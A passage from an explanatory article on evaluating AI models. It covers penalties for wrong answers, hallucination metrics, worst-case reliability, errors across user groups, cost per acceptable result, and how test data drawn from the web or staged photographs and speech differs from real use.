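A tester who wants a model to answer only when it is more than 50 percent confident should therefore deduct 1 point for a wrong answer. The deduction is 3 points for a 75 percent threshold (the paper mistakenly gives 2) and 9 points for 90 percent.

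Take two new models. Out of 100 questions, A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 45.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 |
| about 0.29 | 22% | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 35 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | 5 |

A gives 10 more right answers than B and 35 more wrong ones, so B scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.29 of the credit for a right one. On balance, A's 45 extra answers are right 22 percent of the time, so they are useful only to someone willing to act on answers that unreliable. If the penalty is more than 10 times the credit for a right answer, B's score is also negative, and the user would do better using neither model.

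Scoring an abstention as zero is also an assumption. If a lawyer would have had to look the point up anyway, "I don't know" does almost no harm. But if someone facing eviction gives up after reading that answer, abstaining does harm, and the model should answer at a lower confidence than the formula gives.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on entities in a database of facts, shows how much accuracy can leave out. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave answers that matched the entity's description 38.80 percent of the time. But Llama gave false answers to 30.00 percent of the questions and Gemma to 58.67 percent, because Llama declined to answer far more often. Declining too often, though, makes a model much less useful, as with GPT-oss-20B, which declined 55.93 percent of the questions.

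No single penalty for errors suits everyone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but that this is impractical because the harms depend on the application and its users. It proposes stating the required confidence in the test's instructions instead. The same problem arises in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty trains a model for only one level of confidence, and it proposes a method that lets users set the level.

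Stating the rule beforehand also makes the comparison fairer. If A gave its 40 wrong answers when wrong answers carried no penalty, it might have abstained on many of them if it had been told about a penalty of 3. A firm that rescores old answers under a new rule should therefore treat the result as provisional and, if the choice is close, rerun the test with the rule in the prompt.

### Three metrics and three leaders

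AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, scores the same answers by several rules. At launch it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields that include law, health and software engineering (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Models answer without searching for information. The firm publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. In the terms used above, the penalty is 1 and the required confidence is 50 percent.

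The third metric is the "hallucination rate", which has a narrower meaning than its name suggests:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it measures how often the model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

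In late October 2026 each metric had a different leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. (The firm had just removed questions that had become too easy, so these scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.)

Fable's published net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Carbon's published net score and its hallucination rate of 11 percent together imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. The two are much like the invented models A and B, and Carbon overtakes Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer is a little more than half the credit for a right one. A quiz team might still choose Fable, but the legal charity should prefer Carbon if it needs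 a model to answer from memory.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. In April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that the model had the highest accuracy of any, 57 percent, and a hallucination rate of 86 percent. The 86 percent applies only to the 43 percent of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right, not to all its answers. The model therefore gave false answers to about 37 percent of all the questions, which is still high.

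A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either, since a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the test in September 2026, at 1 percent.

### Ceiling and floor

A model's *ceiling* is what it can do at its best, measured by at least one success in several tries, and its *floor* is what it does every time, measured by success on every try.

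An official who assesses whether a model could help criminals break into computers wants to know how likely it is to succeed at least once in many tries. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of its tries might look harmless in a single-try test, but it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Criminals can keep trying after failures, and they will know when they have got in. This reasoning applies less to making a pathogen, because each try takes laboratory work and it is hard to tell whether one has succeeded. When assessing safeguards, the same official wants to know how likely they are to fail even once. A filter that stops each dangerous request with 99 percent probability has a 63 percent chance of letting at least one through in 100 independent tries.

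Deployers mostly need to know how badly a model can perform, particularly if nobody will supervise it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that standard benchmarks hide this because they measure whether a model can do increasingly specialised tasks. The test they released in November 2026 has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. These come in 136 families of four closely related questions. On the strictest metric, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries.

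Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100 percent on the families when one success in four tries was enough, but when they had to be right every time, they passed 80.5 to 92.4 percent of the families, with an average of 85.8 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

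The drop for the best models is smaller than it would be if errors were random. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right would get all sixteen answers in a family right only 61 percent of the time. The leading models' errors must therefore be concentrated in certain questions, which makes it easier for a deployer to identify the work a model does badly and not assign it to the model. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A law firm whose contracts contain no pictures may therefore face a lower risk of error than the overall score suggests.

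Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates add up in long jobs. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it is more likely to fail a 23-step job than to complete it.

The exam's scores don't show how dependable models are on everyday questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from one initial question, which they kept only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The failure also had to look absurd to an ordinary person. Humanity's Last Exam also selected questions that models got wrong, so both tests make models look worse than an unselected set would. This selection affects the ranking less, though the models used to select the questions, and perhaps their close successors, are at a disadvantage.

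### Who gets the errors

An average can look good while one group of users gets bad results. Suppose the charity's model gives correct advice to 95 percent of the people who ask. It could be right for 98 percent of those who write fluent English, who are nine tenths of the total, and for only 68 percent of the rest. If the developer then improves accuracy for fluent writers to 99.5 percent, the average rises above 96 percent, but the people who most need the help are no better off.

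The charity may not notice the problem in its own test. Only about 40 of 400 randomly chosen questions would come from the smaller group, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on that group's score. To measure that score more precisely, the charity has to deliberately collect extra questions from the group.

A pooled score can also hide differences between types of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work and sorts the tasks into tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". An agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly on all three attempts in 31 percent of the 48 "go" tasks, but in none of the 18 "divert" tasks. Pooling these two tiers would give 23 percent, which would suggest a model that is mediocre throughout. Eleven of the 13 agents scored zero on the "divert" tasks, and the best scored 11 percent.

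How to summarise scores across groups depends on the use. A charity with a duty to serve everyone could rank models by their score for the worst-served group. A law firm might weight each type of contract by its share of the caseload, or by the money at stake, and leave out the types it never handles.

### The cost of an acceptable result

A model's price per token, or even per task, doesn't include the cost of failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and review, by the number of successes.

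Suppose one model drafts contract reviews for $1 each and 60 percent of its drafts are acceptable, while another charges $8 and 90 percent are acceptable. A lawyer has to read every draft, at $40 each time, and when a draft fails, the model writes a new one for the lawyer to read. An acceptable review then costs about $68 from the first model ($41 divided by 0.6) and about $53 from the second ($48 divided by 0.9). If checking were free, the figures would be $1.67 and $8.89.

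This calculation assumes that a new draft has the same chance of success as the last. If the model always fails on certain contracts, trying again wastes money, and the firm should add the cost of having a lawyer do those reviews by hand. It should also add the cost of the errors the lawyer overlooks. If an AI judge checks the work and overrates it, a result will seem cheaper than it is.

What counts as acceptable also depends on the use. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported scores from two tests with different marking rules, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, gave partial credit for unfinished assignments, and Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, gives zero to any work with a material factual error,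 such as an invented citation, however good the rest is. Astra passed that test's assignments more than twice as often as Fable, at about a sixth of the cost. If that cost is per assignment, Astra cost less than a twelfth as much as Fable per passing assignment, not counting any lawyer's time.

Partial credit suits a lawyer who wants a first draft to rewrite, but a lawyer who plans to file the document in court needs the stricter rule.

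### Publishing several metrics side by side

A tester doesn't have to choose between these metrics. Artificial Analysis publishes three for the same answers, so anyone who objects to one can use another, which answers much of the criticism of single scores. If one model leads on every metric that matters to a user, the user has no trade-off to make. When the ranking changes with the metric, as it did for Fable and Carbon, readers can use the published figures to try out whatever error penalty they like.

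Users still have to judge how much harm an error would do them, which the tester can't know, but a rough estimate is often enough. The choice between Fable and Carbon depends on whether the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. A firm that knows the harm is at least equal to the benefit can choose without a more precise estimate. Users who look only at a combined score let whoever combined it decide how much errors count. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for example, takes 10 percent of its total from accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent from avoiding hallucination, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

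Users can't calculate some metrics from published totals. For example, they can't work out how often a model succeeds on every try from a single-try score, or how well it does for tenants who write in a second language from an overall average. To calculate these, they need the result of every try at every question, along with some information about the type of question and who asked it. If the tester ran each question only once, or collected no questions from those tenants, the user will have to run a new test.

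## Comparing test data with the conditions of use

Even a metric that weighs errors exactly as a law firm would can mislead the firm if the test contracts are unlike its own. Drawing the test from a very large collection does not necessarily solve this problem. A collection of several hundred million web pictures, or a few trillion words, probably contains something like every case a user will bring. That is a good reason to train a model on it but a weaker reason to trust a test made from it, because a test score is an average and depends on how often each kind of case appears.

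### What gets into a web collection

Something ends up in a web collection only if someone recorded and posted it, a search engine or crawler found it, and the collectors kept it. Each step favours some things over others.

People mostly record what seems worth mentioning, a tendency researchers call *reporting bias*. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives a standard example from language research: "people murder" is more likely to appear in written text than "people breathe". The bias affects captions too. Someone who posts a picture of a birthday cake may write whose birthday it was, but probably not that the cake is on top of the table. A larger collection contains more captions with the same omission. This may be one reason why larger models and datasets have improved image-text matching on several tasks but not on reasoning tasks.

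Large picture collections can draw far more from some countries than others. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to work out which countries the pictures in two collections came from. Of the ImageNet pictures they could locate, about 45 percent came from the United States, 2.1 percent from India and 1 percent from China. They could locate about two million of the nine million pictures in Open Images. Almost a third of those came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60 percent. The pictures they couldn't locate may be distributed differently, but the difference would have to be very large to make up for the small shares from India and China, the world's two most populous countries.

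Shankar and colleagues also asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label bridegrooms in these pictures as chain mail. The test probably understated the problem, because people found the pictures with web search, which relies partly on image classifiers. Pictures that such software can't recognise were less likely to turn up.

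Test data covers languages just as unevenly. *MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists five earlier tests of how well models read documents, none of which covers any language except English and Chinese.

ImageNet's makers collected candidate pictures from image search engines. A search for "chair" mostly returns pictures with the chair as the main subject, upright and in full view. Paid workers then checked each candidate, and the makers kept only those that a convincing majority had marked as showing the object. This removed wrongly labelled pictures, but also many that were just hard to recognise.

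Combining several web collections doesn't help much. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often thousands of objects and other concepts appeared in four collections of 3 million to 400 million pictures. The counts from different collections had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, even though the collections were gathered and cleaned in different ways. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare.

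Other information never reaches the web. A law firm keeps its supplier contracts in its own files, while the contracts a researcher can download include templates and those that listed companies must file with the US securities regulator. The firm's partners also know things nobody wrote down, such as which supplier caused trouble two years ago. The web has much more advice on how to fight an eviction than information about what happened to the people who followed it.

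### Why size does not cure selection

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much harm selection does to an average. Suppose a population has $N$ members, and each has a value $G$, such as 1 for a person who supports a certain candidate and 0 for anyone else. Let $R$ be 1 for the members that someone recorded and 0 for the rest, and let $f$ be the share recorded. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of the recorded average is

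$$\bar{G}_{\text{recorded}} - \bar{G}_{\text{all}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $R$ and $G$ across the whole population, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$.

The proof starts from the recorded average, which equals the population average of $R \times G$, divided by $f$. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$, divided by $f$. That covariance is $\rho$ times the standard deviations of $R$ and $G$, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which gives the formula. The proof uses only algebra, so the formula holds however the records came about.

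Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being in the sample and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. Suppose 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered a survey with a correlation of that size. If half the population supported a candidate, the error would be 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. This would happen if 0.95 percent of the candidate's supporters and 1.05 percent of everyone else answered.

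To find out how large a random sample would have the same typical error, Meng uses the approximation

$$n_{\text{effective}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

With $f$ at 1 percent and a correlation of 0.005, this comes to about 400, so the 2.3 million answers give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would. Anyone who treated them as a random sample would be very confident in a wrong answer, because they would calculate a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points.

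A random sample works so well because random selection keeps the correlation tiny. In a population of 230 million it is typically about 0.00007, so a correlation of 0.005 is about 76 times larger than chance would produce. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough if the cook has stirred the pot. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), adds that recording 99 percent of a population protects against selection bias, but merely having a lot of data doesn't. Even when half the population is recorded, a correlation of 0.05 makes the data only as informative as a random sample of at most 400 answers.

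The same arithmetic can apply to an AI test. Suppose a model reads 80 percent of 100 million invoices correctly. Tidy invoices are easier to read and more likely to be online, so a test built from online invoices includes 1.1 percent of those the model reads correctly but only 0.6 percent of the others. The test then has a million invoices, and the model scores 88 percent, eight points too high. The correlation between being read correctly and being in the test is only 0.02, yet the test is about as accurate as a random sample of 25 invoices. A random sample of 100 would typically be off by four points, half as much.

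The formula fits AI tests less well than surveys. It needs a finite population, and nobody can list all the future requests to a general-purpose model. Exam questions written specially for a test may not be a sample from any population. The formula also assumes that the recorded values are right, but tests sometimes have wrong answer keys. And because it deals with estimating averages, it can't show how well a model will learn from a skewed collection of data.

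When the formula does fit, each model has its own correlation, because $G$ indicates whether that model succeeds. If a test leaves out crumpled invoices, it overstates accuracy most for the models that have the most trouble with them. If two models have equal trouble with them, the errors cancel out when their scores are compared, which is one reason a ranking can be right even when the scores themselves are wrong. Nobody can calculate the correlation from the collection alone, because it contains no unrecorded cases. To find out how far off a score is, a deployer needs some cases from outside the collection.

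### Building the same test twice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to recreate ImageNet's test set. They took pictures posted on the photo site Flickr at about the same time as the originals and gave paid workers the original instructions for choosing among them. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the 10,000 new pictures, although they should have scored about the same. The best model's accuracy fell from 83 percent to 72.

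The order of the models hardly changed on the new test pictures, and the better models lost slightly less accuracy. This counts against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the old pictures over the years. If they had, the later models should have lost the most, since they had benefited from the most tuning.

Accuracy depended heavily on how many workers had selected each picture. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same Flickr pictures and removed wrong labels from all of them. For the main set, they matched the share of workers who had selected each picture to the shares for the original pictures, and average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they used only pictures that at least 70 percent of workers had selected, it fell by 3.2 points. When they used the ten most-selected pictures in each category, it rose by 2.1 points. This 14-point range was about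 as wide as the range among all the post-2012 convolutional networks (the standard design at the time) they tested.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the drop came from the matching itself. The paper illustrates the problem with two piles of coins, one two-headed and one fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time. The kept coins have the same record as the two-headed ones, but they will land heads less often on the next ten flips. Similarly, when most of about ten workers selected a new picture, that result was more likely to be due to luck than the same result for an ImageNet picture, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs.

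Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers. On average, 85.2 percent of workers selected an original picture and 80.7 percent selected a new one, so the new set was harder. Correcting for this left 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

The correction makes the models look better, but it also shows that score levels are hard to compare across tests. Careful researchers had followed the same recipe with the same source, yet a small difference in how recognisable the pictures were lowered the models' scores by about eight points. If two vendors each build their own "invoice test", the tests will differ in far more ways than that.

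### Pictures that nobody took for the web

A new Flickr sample still contains only what people chose to put on Flickr. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided this by having workers take 50,000 new photographs in their own homes. The workers followed random instructions for each object's rotation, background and camera angle, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the performance of leading image models fell by 40 to 45 percent, although the objects were mostly centred and in full view.

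This drop shows that the models had relied on familiar angles and backgrounds. It doesn't predict how they would do in a particular use, because chairs in real kitchens aren't at random angles. The drop may be much smaller for a shop that photographs its stock upright on a white table, while ObjectNet may be the better guide for a household robot that has to find things where people dropped them.

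Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether models that are more accurate on ImageNet also do better on pictures collected for practical purposes. They took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 percent and retrained each one for six tasks. Among the models above 70 percent, an extra point on ImageNet went with an extra 0.29 points on microscope images of human proteins and 0.11 on wildlife camera pictures. For eye scans, skin lesions, diseased cassava leaves and satellite pictures, the gain was between zero and 0.05 points.

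Fang and colleagues found that the models still had room to improve on the eye scans, which came from a public competition. The winning entry scored 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. With more training data and other changes, an older network, ResNet-50, reached 0.896, while the larger ResNet-152 reached 0.890. Switching to a network that was better on ImageNet was therefore not the way to improve the score.

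Earlier research had found that better ImageNet models also did consistently better on twelve other picture collections, which seemed to show that progress on ImageNet was useful elsewhere. Fang and colleagues found that all twelve came from the web, often through keyword searches. The collections covered food, birds, cars and other subjects, but their pictures were selected in much the same way.

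Since Fang and colleagues retrained every model, their results are about which network design to start from. They don't show how a finished model will score on kinds of pictures it wasn't trained on.

### Does web-scale training solve the problem?

ImageNet's competition data included about 1.2 million training pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from a much larger collection of web pictures and captions. Users can give it a list of categories and ask which fits a picture best without first training it on those categories, which researchers call "zero-shot" use. Its performance was far steadier than that of earlier models when the style or source of the pictures changed. A 2022 study, also led by Alex Fang, attributed this to the diversity of CLIP's training data. This is evidence that a change of data does not always ruin performance, and developers have trained on web-scale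 data ever since.

Researchers disagree about why CLIP works. It may have learned what a chair is in a way that holds for any picture of one, or its training data may have included so many sketches, toys and odd angles that few test pictures were new to it.

Udandarao and colleagues tested how much depends on what a model has seen. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections, counted how often each appeared in the training data, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Among these were ten CLIP models, whose accuracy on a concept followed a simple rule:

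$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{number of training examples})$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between models. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten points, the next ten points take 9,000 more examples, and the ten after that take another 90,000.

Common concepts might also have had more near-copies of the test pictures in the training data, which would explain the pattern even if frequency itself had no effect. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and trained a new model on the rest. Its accuracy fell substantially, but it still did better on common concepts than on rare ones. By the rule above, removing a random quarter of the examples would have lowered accuracy by only about an eighth as much as a tenfold reduction. Similar pictures therefore seem to explain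 part of CLIP's success, though the removal may also have taken out a larger share of the examples for the tested concepts than for others.

They then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

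Web-scale training thus appears to make models perform more consistently mainly across kinds of material that are common on the web, and larger models need fewer examples of each kind. A company whose invoices look like millions of others online can benefit from this without knowing whether the model generalizes or has seen something similar. A hospital with a new type of scanner needs the model to generalize, because the web has no images from that scanner. Most users can only guess how common their cases were in the training data, so they still need to test the model on some of them.

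### Current models on photographs and speech

Today's multimodal models, which handle pictures or sound as well as text, are far more capable than CLIP, but their scores can still depend heavily on the source of the data. For MDPBench, Li and colleagues collected 850 digital pages in 17 languages. They printed each page or displayed it on a screen, then photographed it three times, twice indoors and once outdoors, with creases, shadows, glare and odd angles. Because the photographs show the same pages as the digital originals, any difference in score between the two must come from the photography.

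| Model | Digital pages | Photographs of the same pages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 85.1 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 15.7 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.6 | 63.0 | 22.6 |

An insurer that compared the last three by their scores on digital pages would have seen no real difference. If its customers send phone pictures of receipts, its choice could have changed the score by up to 12 points. *DocPTBench* (2025) had already found large drops in scores on photographed documents, for both specialised document readers and general models.

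Gemini's small drop supports the optimists because it shows that a general-purpose model can handle most of the change. All four developers have released newer models since the test, so the gaps may have narrowed. They probably haven't closed, since visual perception was still the main weakness in Kelly and colleagues' test.

Li and colleagues staged the test photographs, so the mix of creases and glare reflects their choices rather than the photographs an insurer's customers send. Several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, also drafted the correct answers. People corrected the drafts, but any mistake they missed would favour the model that made it.

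Scores also averaged 14 percent lower for languages in non-Latin scripts. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.0 on Portuguese pages and 55.8 on Japanese ones. This comparison is less controlled than the one with photographs, because each language was tested on different pages, and some languages' pages may have had more tables or handwriting.

*CC-OCR V2* (2026) tested 17 multimodal models on documents and labelled every item with ten factors, including lighting, image quality and capture method. Models with similar overall accuracy often failed under quite different conditions.

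Speech recognition errors can rise when several conditions combine. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven widely used systems on recordings of real people in four languages. In English, the average error rate was 4.1 percent when people read sentences aloud and 19.9 percent in conversation. Speaking style may not account for the whole difference, since the recordings came from different collections.

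Tay and colleagues then added short bursts of noise between stretches of speech. The error rate rose from 4.1 to 6.7 percent for read English, but from 19.9 to 87.6 percent for conversation. In Japanese and Korean conversation, it passed 100 percent, which is possible only if a system adds words that nobody said. Simulated landline sound, by contrast, more than doubled the error rate for read English but hardly changed it for conversation.

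A tester who measures the effect of noise using read speech, and tests conversation only in a quiet room, would therefore badly underestimate the errors in a noisy conversation. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) criticises existing tests for treating such conditions one at a time, and it evaluates 40 speech recognition models on accented, emotional and conversational speech with realistic background noise. A combined test like this is closer to what a call centre needs, though separate tests like those of Tay and colleagues are more useful for finding the cause of errors.

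A test's name isn't a reliable guide to where its data came from. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) tests speech models "in the wild", but it uses real text chats read aloud by a computer. Tay and colleagues warn that synthetic speech lacks the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real people, and can make failures look much rarer than they are. Their own data had real voices but simulated noise and telephone effects.

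### A checklist for comparing test data with one's own cases

In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 surveys of machine learning research and divided the failures they found into two groups. Some, such as wrong labels or test items that leaked into training, make a score wrong even for the test's own data. Others arise when people apply a sound score to a different problem. The checklist below covers the second group, so it assumes that the score is right for the test's own data.

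1. Define the cases the score has to cover precisely enough to sample from them, such as "every invoice our suppliers send next year, in whatever form it arrives". Last year's invoices can stand in for next year's.

2. Find out how each test item came to exist. Someone may have taken it from real work, downloaded it, staged it, written it for the test or generated it with a computer. The section of the paper on data collection is a better guide than the title.

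3. Ask what the makers threw away. If they kept only items on which annotators agreed, or only clear scans, the test is probably easier than the work. If they kept only items that earlier models got wrong, it is probably harder.

4. Draw about 50 of your own cases at random and 50 test items, and label both sets for the features likely to matter, such as language, length, image quality, recording device and missing information. Choosing the cases from memory defeats the purpose, because people remember the unusual ones.

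5. If the test has separate scores for these features, weight them by your own shares. MDPBench has three photographs for every digital page, so ChatGPT-5.2's overall score was 68.6 and Kimi-K2.5's was 77.5. For a company that receives 30 percent of its pages as photographs, the weighted scores would be about 79 and 82.

6. Look for features that occur together in your cases but not in the test. Weighting can't correct for these, as the noisy conversations showed.

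7. List what your cases contain that the test lacks entirely, such as a new scanner, a regional form or an agreement that nobody wrote down. The score has no information about these, however many items it is based on.

8. Run the model on a random sample of your own cases and have someone who knows the work mark the results. With 100 cases, the margin of error on the accuracy is at most about ten points. That is too wide to choose between two close competitors, but narrow enough to reveal a drop as large as the one ChatGPT-5.2 had on photographs.

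## Checking whether a score carries over to other tasks

The law firm can try two or three models on its own contracts, but not every model on the market, so it has to draw up a shortlist from published scores. For that, only the ranking of the models needs to carry over from the published tests to contract review. Some large studies have found that rankings carry over well between very different tests, and others have found that they carry over badly. Differences in which models the studies compared explain much of the disagreement.

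### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

Moritz Hardt has made the fullest case for trusting rankings. His department's web page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats it as a puzzle that benchmarks produce valid rankings, given how heavily researchers use them. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on new pictures collected to match ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. However, the new pictures came from the same site as the originals and showed the same categories, and the models had all trained on ImageNet. Any of these could explain why the order held.

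In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) removed all of these explanations at once. They built a dataset the size of ImageNet's competition set, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each, and made it as different as they could in other respects. They took the pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web pictures, and left out every ImageNet category. A language model compared each caption with the dictionary definition of a category, and no person checked the results, so many labels are wrong. The two datasets look so different that a network trained to tell them apart was right 97 percent of the time.

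Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs from scratch on the new pictures, ranging from AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to designs from the 2020s. They gave every design the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, to avoid biasing the results towards the order they expected. The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were lower, at about 40 to 60 percent compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet, but each design's proportional improvement over AlexNet was nearly the same on both sets of pictures.

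Wrong labels alone could produce roughly this pattern. If 30 percent of the test labels were wrong at random, a model that is right 57 percent of the time would score about 40, and one that is right 85 percent of the time would score about 60. Random label errors lower every score by the same factor, so the models' ranking stays the same. This is why Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a benchmark may not need clean labels to measure progress. The ImageNot pictures are also more varied, which probably explains part of the drop.

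Salaudeen and Hardt compared designs, retraining each one on the new data. A firm choosing between finished products can't do that. The nine designs also differ a lot in quality, and when trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, most of the best ones had results too close to tell apart reliably.

Kornblith and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 using existing picture collections. According to Salaudeen and Hardt, the 2019 study found a strong correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy elsewhere, although the ranking of models didn't fully carry over to some smaller and older collections. Kornblith and other researchers later found that models with better ImageNet scores did hardly any better on eye scans and satellite pictures. ImageNot doesn't settle that problem, since its pictures, like ImageNet's, come from the web.

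Text models can also rank similarly on different sets of documents even when their scores change. Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, tested software that sorts documents for libraries, using 62,899 documents that language models had written to order. He compared the results with those on human-written passages and real catalogue records. The models ranked similarly, but their absolute scores did not transfer, so he advises against using the scores to estimate accuracy on a real catalogue. He also cites a set of finance tests on which a model's general rank did not reliably predict its rank in finance.

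### Predicting a scorecard from five tests

Developers now report dozens of scores for each new model, and many of these scores rise and fall together. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, measured how much the scores repeat each other. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Then they hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the rest.

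Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, first stretches the percentage scale at both ends, so that a rise from 98 to 99 counts for more than a rise from 50 to 51. It then predicts a missing score from the model's average, the benchmark's average and a correction based on two underlying factors. They chose two because predictions got worse with more. With half of a model's scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 points.

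One of the factors is a *general factor*, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the difference between models across many tests. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it, and ranking the models by it gives nearly the same order as ranking them by average score. The other factor separates kinds of work, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite earlier research that found a simpler pattern. In a 2024 analysis of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, Ilić and Gignac found that one factor explained 85 percent of the variance.

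If two factors explain most of a scorecard, a few tests should be enough to estimate both factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best five tests and chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, a programming contest rating and a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. Scores on these five predicted a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

That figure makes the method look a little better than it is, because they chose the five tests using the same scores they were predicting. In a stricter trial, they predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only data from models released before it. The median error was 4.83 points when they also had five randomly chosen scores for the new model, and 9.20 points when they had one. In both trials, they counted the scores they already knew as predictions with no error, which also lowers the medians.

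The predictions put 84 percent of pairs of models in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92 percent of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. Such predictions are useful to a developer comparing many versions of a model during training, when a full set of tests can cost thousands of dollars and take days. They are less useful for choosing between two leading models, whose scores may differ by less than the typical prediction error.

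Running any of the other 128 benchmarks can still reveal where a model fails, or whether it has seen the questions before, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't claim that these benchmarks are unnecessary. They also predicted only benchmark scores. Their results make it more likely that a model with high scores on other benchmarks will also do well at reviewing contracts, but they had no law firm's files to check this on.

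### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

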